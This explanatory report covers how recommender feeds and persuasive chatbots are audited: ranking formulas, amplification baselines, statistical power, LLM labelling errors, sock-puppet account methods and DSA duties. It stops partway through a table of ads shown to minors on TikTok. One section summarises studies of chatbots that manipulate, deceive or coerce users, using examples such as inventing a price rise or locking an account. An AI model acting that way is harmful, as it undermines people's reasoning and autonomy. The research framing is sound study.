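# Auditing recommender and persuasive AI systems: methods and legal transparency duties

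## What recommender and persuasive AI systems do, and what auditing them means

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as posts, videos or products, for each user. Facebook, TikTok, YouTube and X all depend on one because each holds far more material than any person could look through. A persuasive AI system is one whose output changes what people believe or do, by design or as a side effect. Most today are chatbots built on large language models, which are programs that learn to generate text from huge quantities of it. An algorithmic audit is a systematic test of how a system behaves, judged against a stated criterion. Academics, journalists and the companies themselves carry out audits, and the EU's law on online services, the Digital Services Act (DSA), requires the largest platforms and search engines to undergo an independent audit every year.

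### How a feed comes together

A recommender system builds a feed in four stages, which Bekavac and Mayer (2026) trace in the "For You" feed of X, formerly Twitter. When a user opens the app, the system gathers about 1,700 candidate posts. Some come from accounts the user follows, and others come from strangers whose posts seem to fit the user's interests. Ranking models then score each candidate by predicting how the user would react to it. Filters, some applied before ranking and some after, remove posts that are too old, that the user has already seen or that carry a safety flag. Finally, the system mixes the ranked posts with advertisements and extras such as suggested accounts to follow.

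An outside auditor sees only the output of this chain. If posts about a strike never appear in a feed, the system may have failed to gather them, scored them low, filtered them out, or displaced them with other modules. The feed looks the same in each case.

Ranking usually rests on a simple formula. For each candidate the model estimates the probability *p* of each kind of engagement, meaning observed actions such as likes, replies, clicks and watch time. The platform gives each kind a weight *w*, and the score is the weighted sum:

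S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

In an invented example, one post is a question to neighbours about a planned road and the other shows a puppy. A like has weight 1, a repost 2 and a reply 10.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a repost | Chance of a reply | Score with reply weight 10 | Score with reply weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road question | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.10 + 0.02 + 0.40 = **0.52** | 0.10 + 0.02 + 0.20 = **0.32** |
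| Puppy photo | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.30 + 0.06 + 0.10 = **0.46** | 0.30 + 0.06 + 0.05 = **0.41** |

With a reply weight of 10, the road question ranks first. With a weight of 5, the puppy post ranks first, although the predictions about the user haven't changed. (The two posts tie at a weight of 8.) *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) reports a real change of this size, in which X's published reply weight fell from 13.5 to 5.0 between 2023 and August 2026. Li and Gao also draw a distinction that matters to any auditor, between predicting a reaction, which can be done more or less accurately, and setting its weight, which is the platform's judgement about what the reaction is worth.

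Scoring a post by adding up its weighted predicted reactions is a design choice. It lets any reaction replace any other at a fixed rate, so a post that nobody wants to answer can still rise on likes alone. Li and Gao rebuilt X's 2023 algorithm in a simulation and found that changing the weights did little to reduce the exposure advantage of posts linking to low-credibility sources, and sometimes increased it. Holding a post back until the model predicted enough replies and quotations did reduce the advantage. Because the users were simulated, this is evidence more about the formula than about what happened on X.

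Some weights count against a post. *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, the Knight First Amendment Institute's analysis of the 2023 code, pointed to the heavy weight on predicted negative feedback, such as a click on "not interested". It also warned that platforms often adjust their weights, so any audit of a ranking formula soon becomes outdated.

Engineers also use engagement to judge the other stages. The *X-Rec Technical Report* (2026), which concerns TikTok, not X, describes a new model for gathering candidates. Its developers tested it by giving it to some users and withholding it from others. Engagement with the specialised content it served rose by about 4.1%, and general engagement by about 0.01%. Such figures may not reflect anything that users value.

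### How a chatbot changes minds

A feed influences people by selecting what they see, while a chatbot can argue with them and answer each objection as they raise it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) summarises experiments on how chatbots persuade. In large trials by Hackenburg and colleagues in 2025, the factual richness of a model's replies mattered more than the model's size or tailoring to the individual. Lin and colleagues likewise found that chatbots persuaded voters in the United States, Canada and Poland by presenting relevant facts and evidence. But Matz and colleagues reported in 2024 that messages fitted to a reader's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive than generic ones. These findings on tailoring may conflict partly because the teams defined personalisation differently.

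Akbulut and colleagues use "persuasion" to mean any influence aimed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour. A chatbot encouraging a customer to switch energy supplier would be an example.

- **Rational persuasion** gives reasons and evidence that the person can examine and reject. The chatbot sets out both tariffs and the arithmetic.
- **Manipulation** bypasses or weakens the person's ability to reason. The chatbot brings up the customer's fear of debt each time they hesitate.
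- **Deception** is a special case of manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief. The chatbot invents a price rise.
- **Coercion** forcibly restricts the person's options. The chatbot locks the account until the customer agrees.

Nudging is different again: it changes how the options appear, for instance by ticking one box in advance, and leaves all of them open.

These distinctions are hard to apply in practice. A chatbot that lists ten true facts in favour of one candidate and none against offers evidence but leaves the listener poorly equipped to weigh it. The definition also covers only *deliberately* circumventing reason, and it is hard to establish what a language model intends. Akbulut and colleagues avoid this second problem by counting manipulative cues in the text.

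They also distinguish the harm in the process of manipulation, which wrongs a person even when it fails, from the harm in its outcome, which depends on whether the person changes their mind or conduct to their detriment. The measurements follow the same division. *Propensity* is how often a model uses manipulative techniques, and *efficacy* is how much people change their beliefs or actions after talking to it. In the experiments of Akbulut and colleagues, propensity did not consistently predict efficacy, so an auditor cannot infer one from the other. Efficacy alone cannot prove manipulation, because people may have changed their minds for good reasons. The law can set a different threshold. The EU AI Act, for example, prohibits manipulation only where it causes or is likely to cause significant harm.

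### Where the two kinds of system meet

Feeds and chatbots are each becoming more like the other. X adapted a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, from the chatbot Grok and uses it to rank its whole For You feed. Bekavac and Mayer quote Mark Zuckerberg telling investors that Meta was "working on merging LLMs with the recommendation systems" of Facebook, Instagram and Threads.

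Users have begun to tell their feeds what they want to see. In February 2026, Threads introduced a feature for this that shares its name with *Dear Algo* (2026), a paper on joining search and recommendation through a language layer. *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026) cites similar tools from Instagram and Bluesky. *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026) describes a design in which the AI starts the conversation. After about 20 items, a button appears. If the user taps it, the assistant describes the feed (mostly food and fashion, for example) and offers directions to explore. A language model writes these options, so their wording becomes part of the recommender. The assistant then asks at most one follow-up question and gradually mixes new material into the feed.

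Chatbots now make recommendations too. Someone who asks one which headphones to buy, or what happened in the news today, gets a selection from a vast pool, as they would from a feed, but in the form of a short answer. Sellers have started shaping content so that AI answers will include it, a practice that *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* (2026) examines. These answers are awkward to audit because they select and argue in the same few sentences, whereas items in a feed have positions that an auditor can count.

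### What makes a test an audit

An audit compares evidence with a criterion. "Forty per cent of the recommended videos were political" is a measurement. It becomes an audit finding only when someone has specified what share would be wrong and why. *Assessing enactment of content regulation policies* (2023) adopts a definition in which the criterion may come from law, societal values, ethical principles or industry standards. The criterion may also come from a platform's own policies. The same study looked for election misinformation in the searches and recommendations of real YouTube users to see how the company carried out its policies.

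Algorithm auditing descends from field experiments on discrimination. Economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed audit studies in the 1970s to detect racial bias in housing. In a later variant, researchers sent employers equivalent résumés under names such as Emily and Lakisha and compared the replies. In *Auditing Algorithms*, Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) proposed auditing internet platforms in a similar way, but saw a large difference in the target. A housing audit estimated how common discrimination was among many landlords, none individually important, whereas an audit of Google or YouTube targets one powerful company that is likely to resist.

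Auditors differ in their independence. In a first-party audit, a company examines itself. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) observes that the risk assessments required by the DSA and the UK's Online Safety Act are partly of this kind. A business partner or customer carries out a second-party audit, and an independent body carries out a third-party audit. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) uses the terms this way, but Eticas' *Adversarial Algorithmic Auditing Guide* (2023) applies "second-party" to internal audits and "third-party" to adversarial ones, which proceed without the company's cooperation. Third-party auditors also differ in their access. A university team and the firm that performs a platform's yearly DSA audit are both third parties, but only the firm can expect to see internal systems. Readers of an audit therefore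 need to know both who the auditor was and what the auditor could inspect.

The yearly DSA audit is a *compliance audit*, in which an appointed auditor checks whether the company meets its legal duties, largely through documents, controls and interviews. A *behavioural audit* feeds the system inputs and records what comes out. To check the DSA's ban on showing minors advertisements based on profiling, a compliance auditor might read the policy, interview the engineers responsible and inspect a configuration setting. A behavioural auditor would set up accounts with a teenager's age, give them different interests and compare the advertisements they receive. Solarova and colleagues argue that the document-based approach developed around financial ledgers and IT controls, where a control that works today will probably work tomorrow, and that it is poorly suited to a constantly adapting feed.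 Panigutti, Fano Yela and colleagues (2025) note in *How to investigate algorithmic-driven risks in online platforms and search engines?* that compliance auditors may also run behavioural tests, with internal access that outside researchers lack.

### The standard designs

Sandvig and colleagues also supplied the first classification of audit designs, and Bandy (2021), in *Problematic Machine Behavior*, revised it while reviewing 62 audits. The main designs, with hired human testers shown separately, are these:

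| Design | What the auditor does | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code audit | Reads the source code, and models or settings where available | Can expose the mechanism | Behaviour also depends on data and settings outside the code |
| Scraping | Sends repeated queries and records the results | Suits public material such as search results | Says little about personalised feeds |
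| Sock puppet | Runs simulated accounts by script or AI agent | Control over what differs between accounts | Artificial behaviour, and conflict with platform rules |
| Human-operated test account | Has testers use accounts by hand | Avoids automation | Few tests, and testers differ in many ways at once |
| Crowdsourced audit | Recruits many people to run tasks or share what they see | Can capture real users' results | Cost, and the difficulty of a representative sample |

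Code audits have the longest history. In the early 1980s, American Airlines ran SABRE, a booking system that travel agents relied on, and arranged its display to favour the airline's own flights. In 1984, US regulators responded by requiring such systems to disclose, on request, the criteria they used to order flights and the weight of each. But Sandvig and colleagues doubted that disclosure would be enough for modern platforms, because harm may arise only when the code runs on particular data, without any line telling the software to discriminate.

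They classed human testers as sock puppets and thought them too slow to produce enough observations. They preferred crowdsourcing, partly because they thought that under US law in 2014, using a script to pose as a user might be a crime, while paying a person to do the same thing probably was not.

In Bandy's list, a "carrier puppet" is a fake user whose actions reach real people. The label regularly causes confusion because it sounds like an account with a human operator. Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak (2024), in *WEIRD Audits?*, renamed the design "repurposing" because researchers turn a platform's own functions into a test. All ten examples they found concerned the delivery of advertisements. Bandy also dropped one of the designs in the 2014 list, in which users simply share records of their normal activity. This design is still used, as data donation, in which real users give researchers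 a copy of their own platform data. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) gives the example of DataSkop, a donation platform that the organisation AlgorithmWatch developed with partners.

Researchers have used these designs unevenly. Of the 176 studies of public-facing platforms that Urman and colleagues reviewed, 87 scraped results without modelling any particular user, and 48 scraped them with simulated user characteristics, the category closest to sock puppets. Another 32 used crowdsourcing, three were experiments by the platforms themselves, and one audited code. Much of this unevenness arises because more studies examined search (78) than recommendation (55). Audits of generative AI began to appear in 2023, and the review includes 13 of them.

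### The order of work

An audit starts with a question narrow enough to answer. "Is this video app bad for teenagers?" is too broad. A workable question is "Do accounts with a stated age of 15 that linger on fitness videos receive more extreme-diet videos than matching accounts that do not?", because it specifies the group, the behaviour that varies and the outcome to count.

**Access** comes next, because it limits which designs are possible. Without the platform's help, a team can run sock puppets or ask teenagers for their data, with appropriate ethical care. With access to internal logs, it could study every such account at once. The team then designs the **test**. Panigutti and colleagues advise deciding beforehand what to measure, what to vary, which other factors could mislead, and what *baseline* (the feed or condition used for comparison) to use. Two identical accounts rarely receive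 identical feeds, so without a baseline an auditor may mistake random variation for an effect.

Suppose the fitness accounts do receive three times as many diet videos. The auditor still has to identify the **legal duty** that bears on the finding. The DSA requires very large platforms to assess and reduce risks to minors, but this duty does not forbid any particular video, so the relevant evidence includes what the company knew and what it did about it. A compliance auditor starts with this step because the duty determines what the audit needs to ask. The last step is **judgement**. The auditor must decide whether the difference is large enough to matter, whether the simulated accounts resemble real fifteen-year-olds closely enough to support a conclusion about them, and whether the company's response was adequate.

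## Turning a concern into a question an audit can answer

"The feed radicalises people" is too vague to audit. It combines a claim about what the system shows with a claim about what that material does to viewers. Anna-Katharina Meßmer and Martin Degeling point out in *Auditing Recommender Systems* that evidence for the first does not establish the second: videos about depression may spread widely without worsening anyone's mental health. Effects on people call for experiments with real users. An audit of the feed can test the first claim, provided the auditor specifies five things. For an invented video app, they might be:

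- **Population:** accounts in Germany with a stated age of 18 to 24 that follow several mainstream news outlets.
- **Exposure:** the first 200 videos each account watches in the recommended feed.
- **Outcome:** the share of those videos that are hostile, meaning that they attack a political, ethnic or religious group.
- **Baseline:** the share of hostile videos in the same accounts' chronological feed, which lists posts from followed accounts, newest first.
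- **Threshold:** 1.5 times the baseline. A feed above that fails.

This question is much narrower than the complaint and leaves open whether viewers become more extreme. But two auditors working from it separately should reach the same conclusion.

### The risk-scenario method

Meßmer and Degeling wrote their method for audits under the DSA, whose list of systemic risks is abstract. It has four steps.

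To plan the audit, the auditor first learns what the company optimises for, who uses the platform, what kind of media it carries and which separate products it contains. TikTok, for example, has separate recommenders for its "For You" feed, "Following" page and search suggestions. The auditor also involves others, including users, researchers and representatives of the groups at risk.

**Defining scenarios.** A scenario names an affected party, their relevant characteristics, the harm, the platform's involvement and the wider effect on society. Meßmer and Degeling draw an example from a *Wall Street Journal* investigation of TikTok. In their scenario, a user in their early twenties who is going through a personal crisis is excessively exposed to videos describing or showing self-harm. The For You recommender is responsible for this exposure, and the wider effect is a worsening mental health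 crisis among young adults.

One risk can produce more scenarios than a team can test, so the auditor has to rank them. Meßmer and Degeling sort scenarios into "high" and "normal" priority according to how many people are affected, whether the harm is reversible, what remedies exist and what the platform already does. A young adult being poisoned by a fake medicine that the recommender promoted is high priority even if there are few such victims. They reject the common approach of multiplying probability by severity, because nobody can objectively estimate how likely such harms are and they find it close to cynical to put a number on damage to someone's self-esteem.

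**Developing measurements.** The auditor lists possible tests and ranks them by *detectability* (how much of the scenario the test can reveal) and *difficulty*. For the self-harm scenario, scraping search results for 30 days would show how much of this material is available. Simulated accounts that scroll for an hour a day and pause on videos about depression would show how the recommender responds. A survey of 1,000 users would show what people experience but not what caused it. Meßmer and Degeling suggest that scraping or platform data together with a survey might be enough. That seems optimistic if the auditor has scraped data but no platform data, since neither scraping nor a survey captures what the For You feed recommends to a user in crisis.

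**Evaluating and reporting.** Auditors interpret the results against the scenario, recommend remedies and document the test so that others can repeat it. Repeating the test unchanged can mislead, however. If a platform bans certain self-harm hashtags, users may switch to new ones, and a second audit that counts the old hashtags will show a false improvement.

Solarova and colleagues object that the method still relies on conventional techniques such as code review and document analysis. This is only partly fair, since the method also includes simulated accounts as an option. A more serious problem is that Meßmer and Degeling acknowledge that the auditor must define "excessively", but their scenario template has no place for a baseline or a threshold. The template in *Audit scenario co-creation methods* (2026), from the Slovak research institute KInIT, has no place for them either, though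 it describes the experiment more exactly, with entries for the question, the algorithm, the user profiles and their actions, the metrics and the timetable. An auditor who uses either template has to add a baseline or threshold to compare the results against.

### The amplification ratio

The usual comparison is the amplification ratio:

A = (share of the content type in the audited feed) ÷ (share under the baseline)

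If 18% of recommended videos and 15% of videos in the chronological feed are hostile, the amplification ratio A is 18/15, or 1.2. Researchers often report this as a percentage change, here +20%. On that scale, 0% means no amplification, and +200% means three times the baseline, not twice.

Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, calculated such ratios for X. They used AI agents to run 1,120 accounts in the weeks after the November 2024 US election, and each account browsed both the ranked For You feed and the chronological Following feed. The For You feed amplified toxic posts by 39% and political posts by 14%. In percentage points, however, political posts rose more, from 38% of the feed to about 43%, while toxic posts rose from 3.9% to about 5.4%. An auditor should therefore report the two shares as well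 as the ratio. The difference between the shares is also safer for small samples, because the ratio is undefined on any day when an account sees no toxic posts in its chronological feed.

Specifying the population is just as important, because a claim about "users of X" can hide differences between groups. Morosini and colleagues found that the feed amplified toxic posts by 80% for accounts with left-leaning personas, but found no significant amplification for right-leaning ones.

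### Choosing the baseline

The baseline can decide the verdict. Suppose the invented feed contains 18% hostile videos and the threshold is 1.5:

| Baseline | Hostile share under it | Ratio | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed of followed accounts | 15% | 1.2 | Pass |
| Non-personalised feed, such as the country's most-watched videos | 10% | 1.8 | Fail |
| Fresh account with no history | 6% | 3.0 | Fail |
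| Videos that users say they want to see | 13% | 1.4 | Pass |

Using a chronological feed as the baseline counts the accounts a person follows as that person's own choice. These users follow accounts that post a lot of hostile material, so by this comparison the recommender adds little. The comparison also covers more than ranking, because a recommended feed usually includes posts from accounts the person doesn't follow. Stray and colleagues add in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) that chronological feeds favour the newest posts and can fill up with spam. They see no similarly natural baseline for YouTube, Netflix or Spotify, and conclude that "amplification" is not well defined for most recommenders.

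Comparing a system's output with a **non-personalised feed** isolates what the system does with information about the user. Even a chronological feed does not strictly meet this standard, because it depends on knowing whom the user follows. A list of the most-watched videos does, but it is still a ranking and therefore not neutral.

Comparing a feed with that of a **fresh account** shows how far it has moved from its starting point. But the platform's algorithm also fills the fresh feed, so this comparison would miss a system that showed hostile videos to every newcomer. *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (Baumann, Arora and colleagues, 2025) used two baselines: each account's own feed before the algorithm had detected its interest, and the amount of that content shown to accounts with a different interest. Accounts that engaged with gaming videos eventually got 67%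 gaming videos, far above both baselines. The early baseline is short, because the algorithm began to respond after an average of about 66 videos for gaming and 140 for food. An auditor who used the first 200 videos as the baseline would therefore include much of the effect.

The baseline of **users' stated choice** comes closest to measuring whether the feed serves them. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli and colleagues report a randomised experiment on Twitter that used both this baseline and a chronological one. The engagement-based feed amplified hostility towards political opponents, and users did not prefer the political tweets it chose. Ranking by stated preference reduced the hostile content but may have reinforced echo chambers.

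*Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*, by Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023), uses another baseline, which is everything published by the accounts a user follows. If those accounts published 1,000 tweets and the user's screen displayed 100, the neutral rate is 10%. If a group of those accounts published 200 of these tweets and 30 of the 200 appeared, the group's rate is 15% and its amplification is +50%.

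The comparison also depends on whether the audit measures what the system offers or what people watch. In the simulations in *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (2023), users who blindly followed recommendations ended up with niche content, while users who chose by preference consumed less extreme material than they would have without a recommender.

The baseline should depend on the complaint. If the complaint is that a platform adds hostility its users never asked for, a suitable baseline is the chronological feed or what users say they want. If the complaint is that the platform exploits what it learns about users, a non-personalised feed is better. Some complaints need no baseline, because the limit can be an absolute number, such as how many self-harm videos a 15-year-old may see in an hour. A platform that exceeds that limit should not pass merely because its chronological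 feed shows as many.

### Twitter's holdout group

The best-known measurement of amplification came from inside a platform. When Twitter introduced its personalised timeline in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users worldwide on the chronological timeline as a holdout, a group deliberately left out of a change. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Ktena and colleagues, 2021) compared this group with a sample of 4% of the other users, looking at tweets by legislators in seven countries between April and August 2020.

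Their ratio uses *reach*, the number of people who encountered at least one tweet from a set, instead of a share of the feed. A tweet counted as encountered when half of it stayed on screen for half a second. In six of the seven countries, the algorithm amplified the main party of the right more than the main party of the left. The gap was widest in Canada (Conservatives 167%, Liberals 43%) and the United Kingdom (Conservatives 176%, Labour 112%). The difference in Germany was not significant.

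When Huszár and colleagues calculated the ratio for each politician separately, party made no significant difference. Both results can be true, because politicians' audiences overlap. Suppose two members of a party each reach 100 people in the chronological group and 150 in an equally large personalised group, so each is amplified by 50%. If both members reach the same people within each group, the party's amplification is also 50%. If they share one audience of 100 in the chronological group but have separate audiences of 150 in the personalised group, the party's reach triples from 100 to 300. The auditor has to decide whether the complaint is about individual politicians or the party as a whole.

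The study is also relevant to radicalisation. Where far-left and far-right parties had substantial representation, Twitter's algorithm generally amplified them less than it amplified moderate parties. This is evidence against the idea that the algorithm favoured extreme politicians in 2020, though it does not cover extreme posts by anyone else.

Randomisation did not remove every problem. People in the holdout group still saw tweets shared by people with personalised feeds, which made the two groups more alike, and Huszár and colleagues thought their figures probably underestimated the effect. Twitter also used the comparison to improve its ranking, so the system under test kept changing. An outside auditor cannot create a holdout group like this one.

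### How much data is enough

Suppose the auditor of the video app runs 30 accounts and each watches 200 videos. That makes 6,000 videos, but they are not 6,000 independent pieces of evidence. Once the system has decided that an account likes hostile videos, it will show that account more of them. The *design effect* measures how much information this clustering costs:

D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here *m* is the number of videos per account and ρ is the within-account correlation, or how much more alike two videos from the same account are than two from different accounts. With m = 200 and ρ = 0.1, D is 1 + 199 × 0.1 = 20.9. The 6,000 videos carry as much information as about 287 independent ones (6,000 ÷ 20.9).

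For a measured share of 18%, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.18 × 0.82 ÷ n). With n = 6,000 it comes to about 1 percentage point. With the honest figure of 287 it is about 4.4 points. More videos per account hardly help:

| Accounts | Videos per account | Total videos | Effective number | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 200 | 6,000 | 287 | 4.4 points |
| 30 | 400 | 12,000 | 293 | 4.4 points |
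| 60 | 200 | 12,000 | 574 | 3.1 points |
| 300 | 20 | 6,000 | 2,069 | 1.7 points |

After 20 videos, the system may not yet have learned the account's preferences, so the last row may be a worse design than it looks. An auditor of personalisation therefore needs both many accounts and long sessions. The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption, which the auditor should replace with an estimate from a pilot run.

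The ratio is less certain than either share. If a separate set of 30 accounts measured the non-personalised baseline at 10%, with the same design effect, the ratio of 1.8 would have a 95% interval of roughly 1.2 to 2.8. The auditor could say that the feed amplifies hostile videos, but not that the ratio exceeds the threshold of 1.5. Using the same accounts for both feeds, as Morosini and colleagues did, usually narrows the interval because it removes differences between accounts. Their interval for toxic posts still ran from +14% to +70%, even with more than 200,000 recorded exposures, because toxic posts were rare and the accounts shared only 14 personas. The team calculated its intervals by resampling whole personas, which is the right way to handle this clustering.

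An auditor must also decide in advance whether a feed fails when the estimate passes the threshold or only when the whole interval does. The first rule will fail some acceptable feeds, and the second will pass some bad ones. The DSA does little to settle this choice because, as Solarova and colleagues note, it sets no specific evidentiary thresholds and leaves the Commission to assess each case.

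### Labelling the content

A person or a model has to decide which videos are hostile. People are slow and disagree with each other. Language models are far cheaper, and *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) reports that they cut labelling costs at Pinterest by more than 90%. Both people and models make errors, and random errors do not simply cancel out.

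Let *r* be the proportion of hostile videos that the labeller catches and *f* the proportion of harmless ones that it wrongly flags. Then:

measured share = r × true share + f × (1 − true share)

Suppose a labeller correctly flags 90% of hostile videos (r = 0.90) and wrongly flags 5% of other videos (f = 0.05). If hostile videos make up 18% of the feed and 10% of the baseline, the measured shares are 20.3% and 13.5%, and a true ratio of 1.8 appears as 1.5. If hostile videos are ten times rarer, at 1.8% and 1.0%, the measured shares are 6.53% and 5.85%, and the same true ratio appears as 1.12, which hides most of the amplification.

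False alarms cause this because they add nearly the same amount to both shares. Missed videos alone would leave the ratio unchanged if the labeller missed the same proportion in both feeds. For rare content, an auditor should therefore accept more misses to get fewer false alarms, as Dobi and colleagues do when they tune their prompts. If the error rates differ between the feeds, perhaps because one contains more slang or sarcasm, the bias can go in either direction.

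When *r* and *f* are known, the auditor can reverse the formula:

true share = (measured share − f) ÷ (r − f)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to language models used as labellers. Estimating *r* and *f* requires a carefully hand-labelled sample from the same feeds. The correction becomes unstable when *r* and *f* are close, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains, and with rare content it is sensitive to small errors in *f*. In the example, estimating *f* at 4% instead of 5% would give a baseline share of 2.2% when the true share is 1.0%. Morosini and colleagues checked their labels for political and polarising posts against 200 hand-labelled tweets. A sample of that size can expose a bad labeller, but it is too small to estimate a false-alarm rate to within one or two percentage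 points.

Human labels can also be disputed. Huszár and colleagues classified US news outlets using two published ratings of media bias. Under one rating, the algorithm amplified partisan sources on both sides more than centrist ones, but under the other, left-wing partisan sources had noticeably low amplification. The ratings disagreed mainly about which outlets belonged on the left, which statistical correction cannot settle.

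### Fixing the choices in advance

By this point the auditor has chosen a population, a baseline, a threshold, a sample and a labelling rule, and different choices could have produced a different verdict. Solarova and colleagues cite evidence that even session length can change an audit's conclusions. Preregistration guards against picking the options that give the most striking result. The auditor deposits a dated copy of the question and analysis plan before collecting any data, as Milli and colleagues did for their Twitter experiment. In an audit without the platform's cooperation, the plan can stay sealed until data collection ends, so the company cannot prepare for the test.

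A plan also separates the main test from later exploration. Morosini and colleagues examined whether changing an account's apparent age, gender or location altered its feed, and estimated 252 effects. Of these, 26 were significant at the 5% level, where chance alone would produce about 13. Joint tests suggested that some effects were real but could not show which ones. The team called this part of its work exploratory and warned against reading the individual effects in isolation. An auditor who picked one of the 26 afterwards and presented it as the original question would have about an even chance of reporting noise.

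## Testing a feed with simulated accounts

An auditor can make sock puppet accounts behave more uniformly than any group of real people would. If several accounts behave identically and differ only in stated age, the auditor can attribute any consistent difference between their feeds to the platform's response to age.

### The procedure

To test whether lingering on fitness videos leads a platform to show a 15-year-old's account more videos about extreme diets, the auditor first creates the accounts. Each must be new, because an old account's history could affect its recommendations. KInIT's *Audit execution and evaluation methods* (2026), which describes the institute's AI-Auditology project, notes that researchers must create accounts partly by hand, since platforms may ask for a phone number or set a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out. The 360 bots in *YouTube's recommendation algorithm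 is left-leaning in the United States* each had a separate phone number, and all posed as men between 30 and 40, so sex and age could not explain differences between their feeds.

The auditor also sets each account's device, location and stated age. For *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) faked each phone's GPS position to place it in New York, Texas or Georgia, and restored every phone to its factory settings each week. *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives* explains that they routed traffic through their own servers because TikTok might have recognised the addresses of a commercial service. *Empire Amplifier* (2026), an audit of YouTube, avoided faking a location by using machines that were physically in Kyrgyzstan. A cheaper option is a browser connected through a proxy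 server in the right country. The auditor should check where the proxy really is, because Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* that some of theirs were not in the country advertised. The stated age comes from the date of birth given at registration.

To show an interest, KInIT's accounts then search for phrases such as "workout", watch the matching videos to the end, like them and bookmark them, typically until they have watched 25. A language model decides whether each video matches, using its description and sometimes a transcript, and a fixed rule chooses the account's action based on that decision. The model has to be fast, because pausing on a video that doesn't match suggests interest in it. In its audit of polarising topics, KInIT then left the accounts idle for a day to give the recommender time to update.

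In the main phase, every account uses the recommended feed at the same time each day, usually for about an hour, and keeps applying its rule. The auditor saves every video, including those the account skips. A slower, more accurate model can label the videos afterwards, and people check a sample by hand.

Finally, the auditor compares the fitness accounts with control accounts that have the same age, location, device and schedule but skip fitness videos. If the controls were also older or ran a week later, the comparison would no longer isolate the effect of watching fitness videos.

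### Why accounts need identical twins

Mosnar and colleagues ran two identical TikTok accounts side by side and compared the hashtags on the videos in their feeds to measure how much the feeds differed. They used *Jaccard similarity*, the number of hashtags two videos share divided by the number of distinct hashtags across the two, averaged over pairs of videos from the two feeds. The average was 10%. The measure is strict, and even videos within one account's feed scored about 20%. Among all their control accounts with the same set-up, similarity ranged from 2% to 28%.

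An auditor needs several identical copies of each kind of account to measure how much feeds differ even when the accounts are the same. In a hypothetical audit, diet videos make up 14%, 12%, 9% and 5% of the feeds of four fitness accounts, an average of 10%, and 7%, 6%, 4% and 3% of the feeds of four control accounts, an average of 5%. With only one account of each kind, the auditor might have compared 14% with 3% and reported an almost fivefold increase, or compared 5% with 7% and reported a decrease.

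A permutation test on all eight accounts estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. There are 35 ways to divide eight accounts into two groups of four. Three of them, including the real division, give a difference that large, so the p-value is 3/35, or about 9%. Even a doubling of the average does not meet the usual 5% threshold here. With three accounts in each group, there are only 10 possible divisions, so the p-value cannot fall below 10% however different the feeds are.

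*Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* compares the order of comments shown to 17 accounts trained to appear left- or right-leaning. Under some videos, the order differed more between the two groups than within each group.

### Advertising shown to minors on TikTok

Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026), in *The DSA's Blind Spot*, used simulated accounts to test the DSA's ban on showing minors advertisements based on profiling. In December 2025, they ran eight accounts on TikTok's website through German internet addresses. Each of the four pairs of accounts had a minor aged 16 or 17 and an adult aged 20 or 21, with the same gender and one shared interest: beauty, fitness, gaming or politics. After a day of training, each account browsed the For You feed for an hour a day over ten days. The team later dropped the politics pair because its feeds had filled with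 AI-generated satire and Pakistani politics, which were hard for both the model and the human checkers to label. The other six accounts received 7,095 videos.

A vision-language model, which interprets images and text, examined three frames from each video and sorted advertising into three kinds. *Formal* advertisements carried TikTok's "Ad" or "Sponsored" label. *Disclosed* ones carried a "Paid partnership" or "Promotional content" label that the creator had switched on. *Undisclosed* ones had neither kind of label but showed signs of selling, such as a discount code, a brand endorsement or the hashtag #ad.

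Two of the researchers checked 113 videos by hand. One agreed with the model's classification in 102 cases and the other in 100. But outsiders cannot see whether a creator was paid. A creator who praises a lipstick she bought herself may look just like one paid by the manufacturer, so the last category is best read as *apparent* undisclosed advertising.

| Account | Videos | Formal ads | Disclosed ads | Undisclosed ads | All ads as share of feed |
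|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty, 16 | 651 | 21 | 8 | 140 | 26.0% |
| Beauty, 21 | 1,088 | 6 | 8 | 232 | 22.6% |
| Fitness, 17 | 876 | 0 | 1 | 44 | 5.1% |
| Fitness, 20 | 2,341 | 301 | 10 | 223 | 22.8% |
| Gaming, 16 | 868 | 7 | 5 | 39 | 5.9% |
| Gaming, 21 | 1,271 | 208 | 20 | 73 | 23.7% |

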